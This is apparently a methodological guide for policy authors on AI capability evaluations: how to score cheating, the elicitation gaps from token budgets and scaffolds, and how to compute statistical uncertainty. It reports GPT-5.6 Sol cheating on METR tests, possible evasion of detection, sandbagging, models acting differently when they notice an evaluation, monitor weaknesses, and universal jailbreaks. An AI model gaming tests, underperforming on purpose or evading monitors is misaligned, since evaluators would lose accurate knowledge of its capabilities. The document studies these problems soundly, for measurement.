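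METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If evaluators count cheating as failure, they probably understate the model's capabilities, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do.

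Dropping the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs hard tasks that the model fails in order to place an upper limit on a time horizon. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the suite's 228 tasks designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Without the dropped results, the shorter tasks provide little evidence of where the model's success rate would fall to 50%, so the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

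METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The result depended heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it treated them, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It has since added much longer tasks to its suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should ease the shortage of long tasks but not reduce the cheating.

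METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This evidence is weaker than a measurement would have been, because the scores came from the company under evaluation and extrapolating from a trend would miss a model that breaks from it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information.

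METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so overt, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in a future model could be a bad sign, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* raises a similar doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol, because mentions of being tested were far rarer in its output than in GPT-5.5's. A falling cheating rate is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator can show that its detection still works.

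### Reporting the scoring rule

CAISI suggests discarding attempts that break the rules when they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. Either can be reasonable, but the report should state which rule the evaluator used. Suppose a model passes 500 of 1,000 attempts and 48 of those passes came from cheating, the rate CAISI found on CVE-Bench. The score is 45.2% if the evaluator counts them as failures, 47.5% if it discards them and 50% if it counts them as successes. With only three such passes, the rate on Cybench, all three scores round to 50%, and a note on the rule is enough.

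The report should show the alternative calculations whenever they change the answer to the question being asked. All three calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol support the claim that it could complete hour-long software tasks at least half the time. They give different answers on whether it was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. A report that gave only the "11.3 hours" figure would imply that GPT-5.6 Sol was behind, when that result depends on the choice of scoring rule. A minister could safely say, "METR's estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, and METR did not consider any of the figures reliable."

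## Estimating how far a score understates a model

Even when nobody has cheated and the tasks are sound, a score measures only what a model did with the tools, tokens and attempts the evaluator allowed. The model might have succeeded at more tasks with better tools or more tokens and attempts, so most capability scores are lower bounds. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and what the model could achieve with better elicitation.

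A score may understate a model's capabilities because the model ran out of tokens, worked in a poor scaffold, got too few attempts or refused the task. The evaluator may also have had no access to fine-tuning, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Evaluators can't measure the whole gap because nobody knows the best possible setup, but they can change one condition at a time and measure how much the score changes.

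### AISI's study of test-time compute

*Test-time compute* is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, examined how much it matters by testing six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert questions from many academic subjects) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations). It also reused AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 short cyber tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

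The researchers made three changes to the usual setup. They raised the token budget to between 5 million and 30 million per attempt, depending on the benchmark. They added *context compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with the model's own summary so the run can continue past the limit on how much text the model can take in. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but stopped an attempt once the model was repeating itself. In half of the attempts, they told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct (*oracle feedback*), and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved.

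Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition. An attempt counts as a failure until the model first submits a correct answer, and as a success from then on. The *capability curve* plots the average success rate across all attempts against tokens used. Every point on the curve comes from the same long runs, so it may slightly understate performance at low token counts, because an agent that knew it had few tokens might have spent them more carefully.

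The table shows how much the average score rose from the budget typically used in published evaluations to the largest budget tested. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
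| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

A small gain can mean that the usual budget is already large, as with SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench the usual budget is tiny, but all six models levelled off within it. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when an agent can search, use tools and check its own work, which a medical conversation hardly allows. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the researchers used only twelve problems, so each one counts for 8.3 points.

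Scores also depended on the number of attempts. On HLE, splitting the 5 million tokens among ten attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%, with a question counted as solved if any attempt got it right. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 2.8 points, and three of the newer models did worse, possibly because hard problems benefit more from one long attempt than from ten short ones.

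### Relative gains or percentage points

AISI's blog post about the study, *More compute, more capability*, gives figures that look much larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on maths and academic tasks, with HLE capped at 5 million. AISI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reported the first figure as success rates increasing "by up to 25 percent", which a reader could take to mean a rise from 40% to 65%.

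The 22% fits well as a relative gain. FrontierMath rose 11.7 points, from about 50.8% to 62.5%, which is a relative gain of 23%. The 22% cannot be an average gain in percentage points, because HLE gained only 11.9 points, even over a wider range of budgets, and FrontierMath gained only 11.7. The 25% for software is probably relative too, although the paper gives no gain for exactly that range. The two software benchmarks ended at about 66% on average, so a relative gain of 25% would be a rise of about 13 points, from 53%.

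This is consistent with the tiny software gains in the table, because the blog post starts at 1 million tokens and the table starts at 7.3 million and 16 million. An author who quotes the 25% should give the starting budget and say that the gain is relative, or better, ask AISI for the two success rates.

### What larger budgets revealed in cyber tests

Around 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks, or about six tasks if that refers to the full set of 71, were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. The 8% is a share of tasks, so it does not mean that the average success rate rose by 8 points.

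The effect on time horizons was larger. AISI estimated the 80% horizon by cutting off the same runs at different token budgets. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For one other recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend in the 80% horizon was therefore about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a published doubling time depends partly on the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the advantage of newer models mainly to solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings were less consistent. Newer models did better on average, but they did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

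### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks

AISI compared the time that each task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The data covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^α

Here c is a constant and the exponent α is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five times as many tokens if α is 0.7, and ten times as many if α is 1.0.

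AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the tokens needed for other tasks scaled with expert time from that point, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would be enough for tasks of up to about 1 hour 40 minutes with an exponent of 1.0, or 35 minutes with 0.7. The evaluator would record nearly every longer task as a failure, however able the model was. This is a rough calculation from a single task, and AISI reports significant variation around the trend, so some long tasks will fit under the cap.

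AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures rise faster than AISI's power law predicts. Under the power law, a task 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens, so a few thousand tokens for a one-minute task would become at most a few hundred thousand for an hour-long one. The technical paper behind the power law had not appeared when AISI published the post, so the exponent is safer to quote than the rule of thumb. Neither should be extended beyond software and cybersecurity.

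Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task also costs more when a person does it. If tokens and human hours grow together, the model's cost as a share of the human's stays constant. Higher spending at long horizons is therefore a warning sign about usefulness only when that share rises. Redwood Research illustrates the argument with invented data, but it still gives report authors a good reason to show the cost of the same work done by people alongside any capability curve.

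### When more tokens do not help

An agent that hits its token limit would not necessarily score higher with more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly used up its token budget on the Cybench cyber tasks but improved only negligibly with a much larger one.

The model may have spent its tokens on approaches that didn't work. Reading the end of such runs shows whether the agent was still making progress when it stopped.

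Other studies disagree about how long the gains last. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that longer runs stopped helping after a point. Separate attempts helped less than they might have, because models often produced a right answer but couldn't identify it. However, that study left out methods that compress the context, and AISI's long runs depended on such a method. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that each tenfold increase eventually helped less than making more independent attempts would be expected to. Together, the studies support testing at large budgets but give no reason to expect the same gain from every increase.

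### Scaffolds, refusals and fine-tuning

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report compares two trend lines for SWE-bench, a set of software bugs. One shows the strongest model in a minimal scaffold, and the other shows the strongest model in the best scaffold outsiders had built. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffold increased the average success rate by almost 40%. The wording suggests a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 56%. The gap later narrowed, which could mean that newer models need less help, that the benchmark was running out of hard problems, or that scaffold builders had not caught up with the newest models.

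AISI spent two weeks improving a cybersecurity scaffold for one leading model, with changes to its instructions and tools. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens a non-optimised one needed, so a token cap that is too low for one scaffold may be adequate for another. It isn't clear whether AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had used for tuning, because the main text refers to the development set and the caption refers to a separate set. If it did, the gain on new tasks would probably be smaller.

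A model's refusals are weak evidence of what a determined user could obtain from it. AISI found *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it tested. Under these attacks, the systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have. A low score caused by refusals is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards rather than its ability.

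The effect of fine-tuning is harder to estimate, because outside evaluators often cannot fine-tune the model. AISI's persuasion research found that training small open-source models for persuasion can make them rival larger and more expensive ones. Leaving fine-tuning out of an evaluation matters most when anyone can download the model's weights, because attackers can fine-tune it in ways the evaluator never tried.

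### Sandbagging and test awareness

All the remedies so far assume that the model is trying to do well. AISI's experiments confirmed that models can subtly underperform when told to, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier. To see whether models do this without being told, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. It found no model openly reasoning about intending to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

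That result is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor works. Monitors that read the transcript and probes that look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity were both less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools. Honest mistakes become more common on harder tasks, and monitors sometimes cannot distinguish them from deliberate ones. A drop in score from one model to its successor is also weak evidence of deliberate underperformance, because newer models often do worse on particular tasks for ordinary reasons.

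Mentions of being tested are rarer in GPT-5.6 Sol's output, but this is also inconclusive, since the model may notice tests without writing this down. An author can report that reviewers found no sign of sandbagging and name the method they used, but no current method can establish that the model did not sandbag.

### When the test is too generous

Some test conditions raise a score above what a user would get. In AISI's study, an attempt earned credit if any of its submissions was correct. On HLE, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer can't give that feedback, but an attacker often can, because an exploit either works or fails.

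Scoring a model by its best submission also raises its solve rate. When McFadyen and colleagues re-scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission instead, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

The author should list generous conditions like these, or a cyber range without defenders, separately from the conditions that lower a score.

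### From a curve to a sentence

The evaluator should start at a typical budget and raise it until the curve flattens or the money runs out. AISI's study has a simple test for flatness:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the researchers treat anything below 1 as a plateau. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the short cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. The rule is sensitive to the number of tasks in the test. With five attempts at each task, a single success in the second half of the budget gives 0.94 on a test of 71 tasks, which counts as a plateau, but 5.5 on a test of twelve. The author should therefore report the number of late successes as well as whether the model reached a plateau.

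A single long run is affordable, but a full set can cost thousands of dollars. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, compared with 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each in the full evaluation. However, the shorter runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is what ministers usually ask about.

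Next, the evaluator should run at least a sample of the tasks in a second scaffold and list everything they did not try, such as fine-tuning or testing a version without safeguards. Such lists are rare. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used, and 42 gave no token budget.

The wording of the claim can then follow from the evidence:

| Wording | When to use it | Example |
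|---|---|---|
| "can" | The model succeeded, and reviewers ruled out cheating | "The model can complete this simulated attack, and did so in three of ten attempts." |
| "at least" | The score was still rising, or the evaluator left likely improvements untried | "The model's 80% time horizon on these cyber tasks is at least 14 hours." |
| "did not, under these conditions" | The model failed | "The model did not complete the attack in five attempts of up to 100 million tokens, using one scaffold." |

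The table omits "cannot" because no number of failures proves that a model lacks a capability. The closest evidence is a flat curve in several scaffolds, and even then the author should name the conditions. "At least" also needs care because it accounts only for the elicitation gap, and chance error could still put the true value below 14 hours.

### The highest budget or a realistic one

Evaluators disagree about which token budget a policy report should rely on. AISI argues that policymakers need accurate estimates of the most a model can do. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold for dangerous capability. Tokens also tend to get cheaper, so an attack that only a state could afford when a model is released may become affordable to a criminal while the model is still in use.

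The argument for testing with a realistic budget is that a minister learns little about the present threat from a capability ceiling that nobody will pay to reach. Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost first falls, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. An attacker gets the most for the money at the lowest point but won't necessarily stop there, because someone after one valuable target may pay several times the most economical price.

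For some tasks the two budgets are close. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per attempt at The Last Ones, or $4 for each hour a human expert would need. Ten attempts would cost $800, which a small criminal group could easily afford. The dispute matters more when a success takes billions of tokens or a specialist team spends weeks on the scaffold.

An author can serve both purposes with a capability curve that marks how much a lone user, a criminal group and a state could plausibly spend. METR (2026) plots scores against spending for people as well as agents. If there is room for only one score, the choice should depend on the decision it will inform. For a threshold meant to trigger safeguards, it should be the score at the highest budget the evaluator can afford, because missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake. A department deciding whether to buy a system needs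 the score at the price it would pay.

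## Calculating the uncertainty of one evaluation

Even with the scaffold and token budget fixed, a second run of the same evaluation would give a slightly different score, and another set of tasks might give a very different one. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance error. One set of results can have several standard errors, depending on what quantity the score should estimate, so the author first has to choose that quantity, which statisticians call the *estimand*.

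### Two claims from one score

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published in February as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all the similar tasks that could have been in it. The percentage of successes can estimate either one, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's results vary between attempts, so enough attempts would reduce the standard error almost to zero. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the evaluator may have picked unusually easy or hard tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks cannot correct for that.

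Policy claims are usually about generalized accuracy, because policymakers want to know how well a model performs beyond the particular tasks in a benchmark. Benchmark accuracy matters when the claim is about those fixed tasks, as when a company's policy sets a pass mark on a particular test.

The author also has to decide how much each task counts. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) reports that a small model, Gemma 2 2B, scored 53.2% on MMLU when every question counted equally and 54.6% when each of the 57 subjects did. Its scores by subject ranged from 22% to 81%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. For a claim about exam subjects in general, the sample is the 57 subjects, and the standard error is about 2 points (15/√57). Treating all 14,042 questions as independent would give a standard error of 0.4 points.

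### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 10 attempts at each of 40 cyber tasks. The average success rate is 0.5. The success rates for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.35, so the model nearly always solves some tasks and hardly ever solves others.

The AI Security Institute's Trends Report divides the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks:

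standard error = 0.35 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.055

This figure suits a claim about similar tasks, because it reflects how much the result would change with a different sample of 40.

For a claim about these 40 tasks only, the evaluator needs the variation within each task. With K attempts at each of T tasks and an observed success rate p for each task, the formula is:

standard error = √(sum of p(1 − p) ÷ (K − 1)) ÷ T

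In the example, p has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.35²) = 0.1275. The standard error is therefore √(40 × 0.1275 ÷ 9) ÷ 40, or about 0.02.

A third calculation is common and wrong here. It treats the 400 attempts as independent and gives √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Claim it suits |
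|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between tasks | 0.055 | 39% to 61% | Success on tasks like these |
| Variation within tasks | 0.02 | 46% to 54% | Success on these 40 tasks |
| 400 independent attempts | 0.025 | 45% to 55% | Neither |

The third figure would be right if the evaluator had used 400 different tasks with one attempt at each, or if all 40 tasks were equally hard for the model. Equal difficulty is implausible, because the tasks' success rates would then vary by chance alone, with a standard deviation of only about 0.16. The figure understates the uncertainty of a claim about similar tasks and slightly overstates the uncertainty of a claim about these 40.

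NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, shows the same problem on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evidence that model A outperforms model B on the test can therefore be too weak to show that it is better at the ability the test represents.

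The AI Security Institute's error bars extend one standard error on either side of the score, so they cover about 68% of chance variation. In the example, they would run from 44% to 56%. A 95% interval would be about twice as long, so a reader who mistakes the bars for 95% intervals will be overconfident in the score.

### More attempts or more tasks

The example also shows that an evaluator who wants to make a general claim gains more from adding tasks than from repeating the same ones. Doubling the attempts at each task from 10 to 20 would reduce the standard error for similar tasks only from 0.055 to 0.054. Spreading the original 400 attempts over 80 tasks, with five at each, would reduce it to 0.041, although new tasks cost money to write and check.

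Repeated attempts matter more for claims about a fixed benchmark. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for the whole benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even with the temperature set to zero. By their power analysis, as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), evaluators need about nine runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

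The tasks also have to be independent, as the Trends Report's method assumes. If the 40 tasks in the example were ten puzzles, each in four near-identical versions, the evaluator would effectively have ten tasks, and the standard error would be 0.11. The author should ask how many tasks share a code base, a target system or a template, and count each such group as one observation if its results nearly always agree.

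### Ten runs at "The Last Ones"

The usual formulas become unreliable with very few observations. AISI's cyber ranges are an important case because ministers hear about the results, each of which is based on a handful of runs. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes The Last Ones and a second, 7-step range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

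Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* compared this with "only 3 out of 10" for the earlier version, which could lead readers to conclude that the success rate had doubled.

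The *Wilson interval* is a standard method for small counts. For a success rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson method pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and never gives values below 0% or above 100%. It also gives a more sensible result when every run fails. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model always fails, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

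The interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31% to 83%. Overlapping intervals do not prove that the two checkpoints were equally capable, so a direct test is better. If they were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap of at least three successes would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint. At the limit of about $80 a run from its compute study, all 84 runs would have cost at most about $6,700.

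Other evidence suggests that the later checkpoint really was better. It completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the April version, which Anthropic gave to partners, as much stronger than the early version. An author can reasonably write that the model improved, but should cite this evidence rather than say that its success rate doubled.

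One genuine success would establish that the model "can" complete The Last Ones, so that claim needs no interval. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds, and the Wilson interval for that rate applies only to this range. We can't calculate a standard error for company networks in general, because the sample contains only one network.

The shaded bands in AISI's chart of progress through the range show the lowest and highest run at each token budget, though they look like confidence intervals. Adding runs tends to narrow a confidence interval but can only widen a band between extremes. Some older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that. If results follow a bell curve, the gap between the lowest and highest of 15 runs is on average about 50% larger than for five, so a band can narrow at 10 million tokens simply because there are fewer runs.

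### Models of tasks and abilities

The formulas so far use only one model's results. An evaluator who has tested several models on the same tasks can learn more by analysing them together, because each result also carries information about how hard the task is. Keller and colleagues use *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs) for this. To avoid confusion with AI models, "statistical model" here always means the equations. A simple version is:

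successes of model i on task j ~ Binomial(attempts, pᵢⱼ)

ln(pᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ

bⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

In the first line, each attempt succeeds with probability pᵢⱼ. The second line converts this probability into log-odds, a scale without upper or lower limits, on which effects can be added. μ is the overall level, aᵢ is the effect of the AI model and bⱼ is the effect of the task, which is positive if the task is easy. If μ is 0, a model with an effect of 0.5 succeeds 88% of the time on an easy task with an effect of 1.5 (log-odds of 2), and 18% of the time on a hard task with an effect of −2. The third line treats the tasks as a sample from a population whose difficulty varies with standard deviation σ, so the evaluator can make claims about tasks outside the test.

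The analysis then goes through these steps:

1. Software finds the values of μ, a, b and σ that best fit all the results.
2. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator averages the estimated success probabilities over the tasks in the test.
3. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages over many imaginary tasks drawn from the fitted distribution of difficulty.
4. The evaluator checks whether data simulated from the fitted equations look like the real results.

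Skipping the third step can produce a large error. If a task of average difficulty has log-odds of 1.5, the model solves it 82% of the time. But if σ is 2.5, the average success rate over all tasks is only about 70%, because hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks can raise it.

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* uses similar equations but also gives each unknown quantity a *prior*, a stated range of values considered plausible before seeing the data. "Hierarchical" means that the model can group tasks into subjects and subjects into wider domains. The software combines the priors with the results and draws thousands of plausible sets of values. The middle 95% of the draws for a quantity forms its *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the equations and priors are right.

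### How estimates borrow strength

Both methods pull extreme estimates towards the group average, and they pull harder where there is less data. Statisticians call this *partial pooling* or borrowing strength. For simplicity, the following rough calculation for the 40-task example uses success rates directly. The observed variance between tasks is 0.1225 (0.35²), of which about 0.014 comes from chance in the 10 attempts and 0.108 from real differences in difficulty. The weight on a task's own result is the share of the variance that comes from real differences, 0.108 ÷ 0.1225, or about 0.88. A task that the model solved in all 10 attempts therefore gets an estimate of 94%, between its own 100% and the average of 50%. With only one attempt per task, the weight would be 0.43, and a task solved on that attempt would get an estimate of 72%.

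Partial pooling is sensible because one success is poor evidence that a model always succeeds. But the tasks need to be similar. If a set of routine puzzles includes one of a completely different kind, partial pooling will pull the estimate for that puzzle towards the results on the others, which have little to do with it.

### What the published tests found

Keller and colleagues tested GLMMs on simulated data and on 22 leading models across three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). Well-specified GLMMs gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to the simpler formulas, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions, so the narrower intervals are only as reliable as those assumptions.

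The fitted equations also show why scores vary. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both the word problems about tables of penguins and the tests of logical validity in BIG-Bench Hard. Results on the penguin problems were more consistent for any one question than on the logic tests, but differed more between questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. So if a report sorts tasks into "apprentice" and "expert" levels, a model's failures may not follow that order.

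AISI's *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents the Bayesian counterpart, a framework and software for hierarchical analysis aimed especially at evaluations with fewer than 20 observations. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

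Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than these intervals and may mislead. Most of the difference in width disappears when both methods use 95% intervals. A conventional 95% interval for the same data would be about 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. With thousands of questions and only two domains, the choice of method hardly affects the intervals.

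Using HiBayES matters more for the overall score. A simple average of all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning, while HiBayES puts the overall figure midway between the scores for the two domains. The difference arises mainly because HiBayES estimates performance on the average domain rather than the average question, and an author could do the same without Bayesian software.

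Luettgau and colleagues also analysed GAIA, a test of 165 tasks for AI assistants that use tools. They had 11,650 observations from four models, some of which they ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, models passed either every attempt or none. The ordinary binomial equation fits such data badly, so they tried a *beta-binomial* one, which gives each task its own success probability, drawn from a distribution around the predicted value. That distribution can have most of its weight near 0 and 1. This version predicted the data better, and they recommend it for agentic evaluations.

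### When the equations are wrong

An ordinary binomial equation that ignores real differences between tasks makes the same mistake as the calculation with 400 independent attempts. It treats ten failures at one impossible task as ten separate pieces of evidence, so its intervals are too narrow. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers a newer method that fits mixtures of beta distributions, for evaluators who can run only a few attempts. It acknowledges a related weakness, which is that the method ignores difficulty shared between models.

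Priors can also mislead. In their coding and reasoning test, Luettgau and colleagues used what they call a mildly informative prior, which put the expected difference between the two domains at only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or 2 to 3 percentage points near the middle. The real difference was about 1.8, and thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. With ten questions per domain, the same prior would have made the two estimates almost equal, and a report would have missed a gap of 37 percentage points. Evaluators most want help from a hierarchical model when samples are small, which is also when the prior has the most influence. A report's author should rerun the analysis with a wider prior and report both results if the conclusion changes.

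Luettgau and colleagues list several checks on the software, such as whether separate runs of the calculation settle on the same values. These checks can show that the computation worked, but a badly chosen equation can pass them all. Simulating new results from the fitted equation is a better check. If the real data have 15 tasks with no successes and the simulations rarely produce more than three such tasks, the equation is wrong for those data.

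One of the framework's rules for comparing models also needs care. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, with an interval of about 11% to 60%, and another in 300 of 600, with an interval of 46% to 54%. Under this rule, they would count as equal, though the first model's true success rate could easily be 20%.

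Bayesian results are most useful to policymakers when a policy sets a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether a score of 24.9% should count as harmless and 25.1% as risky when the threshold is 25%. It is better to report the probability that the true value is above the threshold. If the threshold in the 40-task example were 45%, that probability would be about 82% for tasks of this kind and over 99% for the 40 tasks themselves, assuming a flat prior. The policy would have to specify which of these probabilities to use and how high it must be to trigger action.

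### Average success and consistency

An average score hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with *outcome consistency*:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. The 40-task example scores 0.49. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the success rate.

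The consistency score also depends on the number of attempts per task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but random variation makes its observed success rates more extreme, so its expected score is 1 divided by the number of attempts. That is 0.2 with the five runs per task that the Princeton researchers used, and 0.1 with ten. Consistency scores from evaluations with different numbers of attempts are therefore comparable only if they have been corrected for this effect.

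The Princeton researchers told NIST that reliability had improved less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of the score. Another part measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only needs the right answer. An official who wants to know whether a system will work every time should ask for outcome consistency on its own.

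Counts of repeated success are easier to understand. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using Claude Code as the scaffold, on planning and optimisation tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 |
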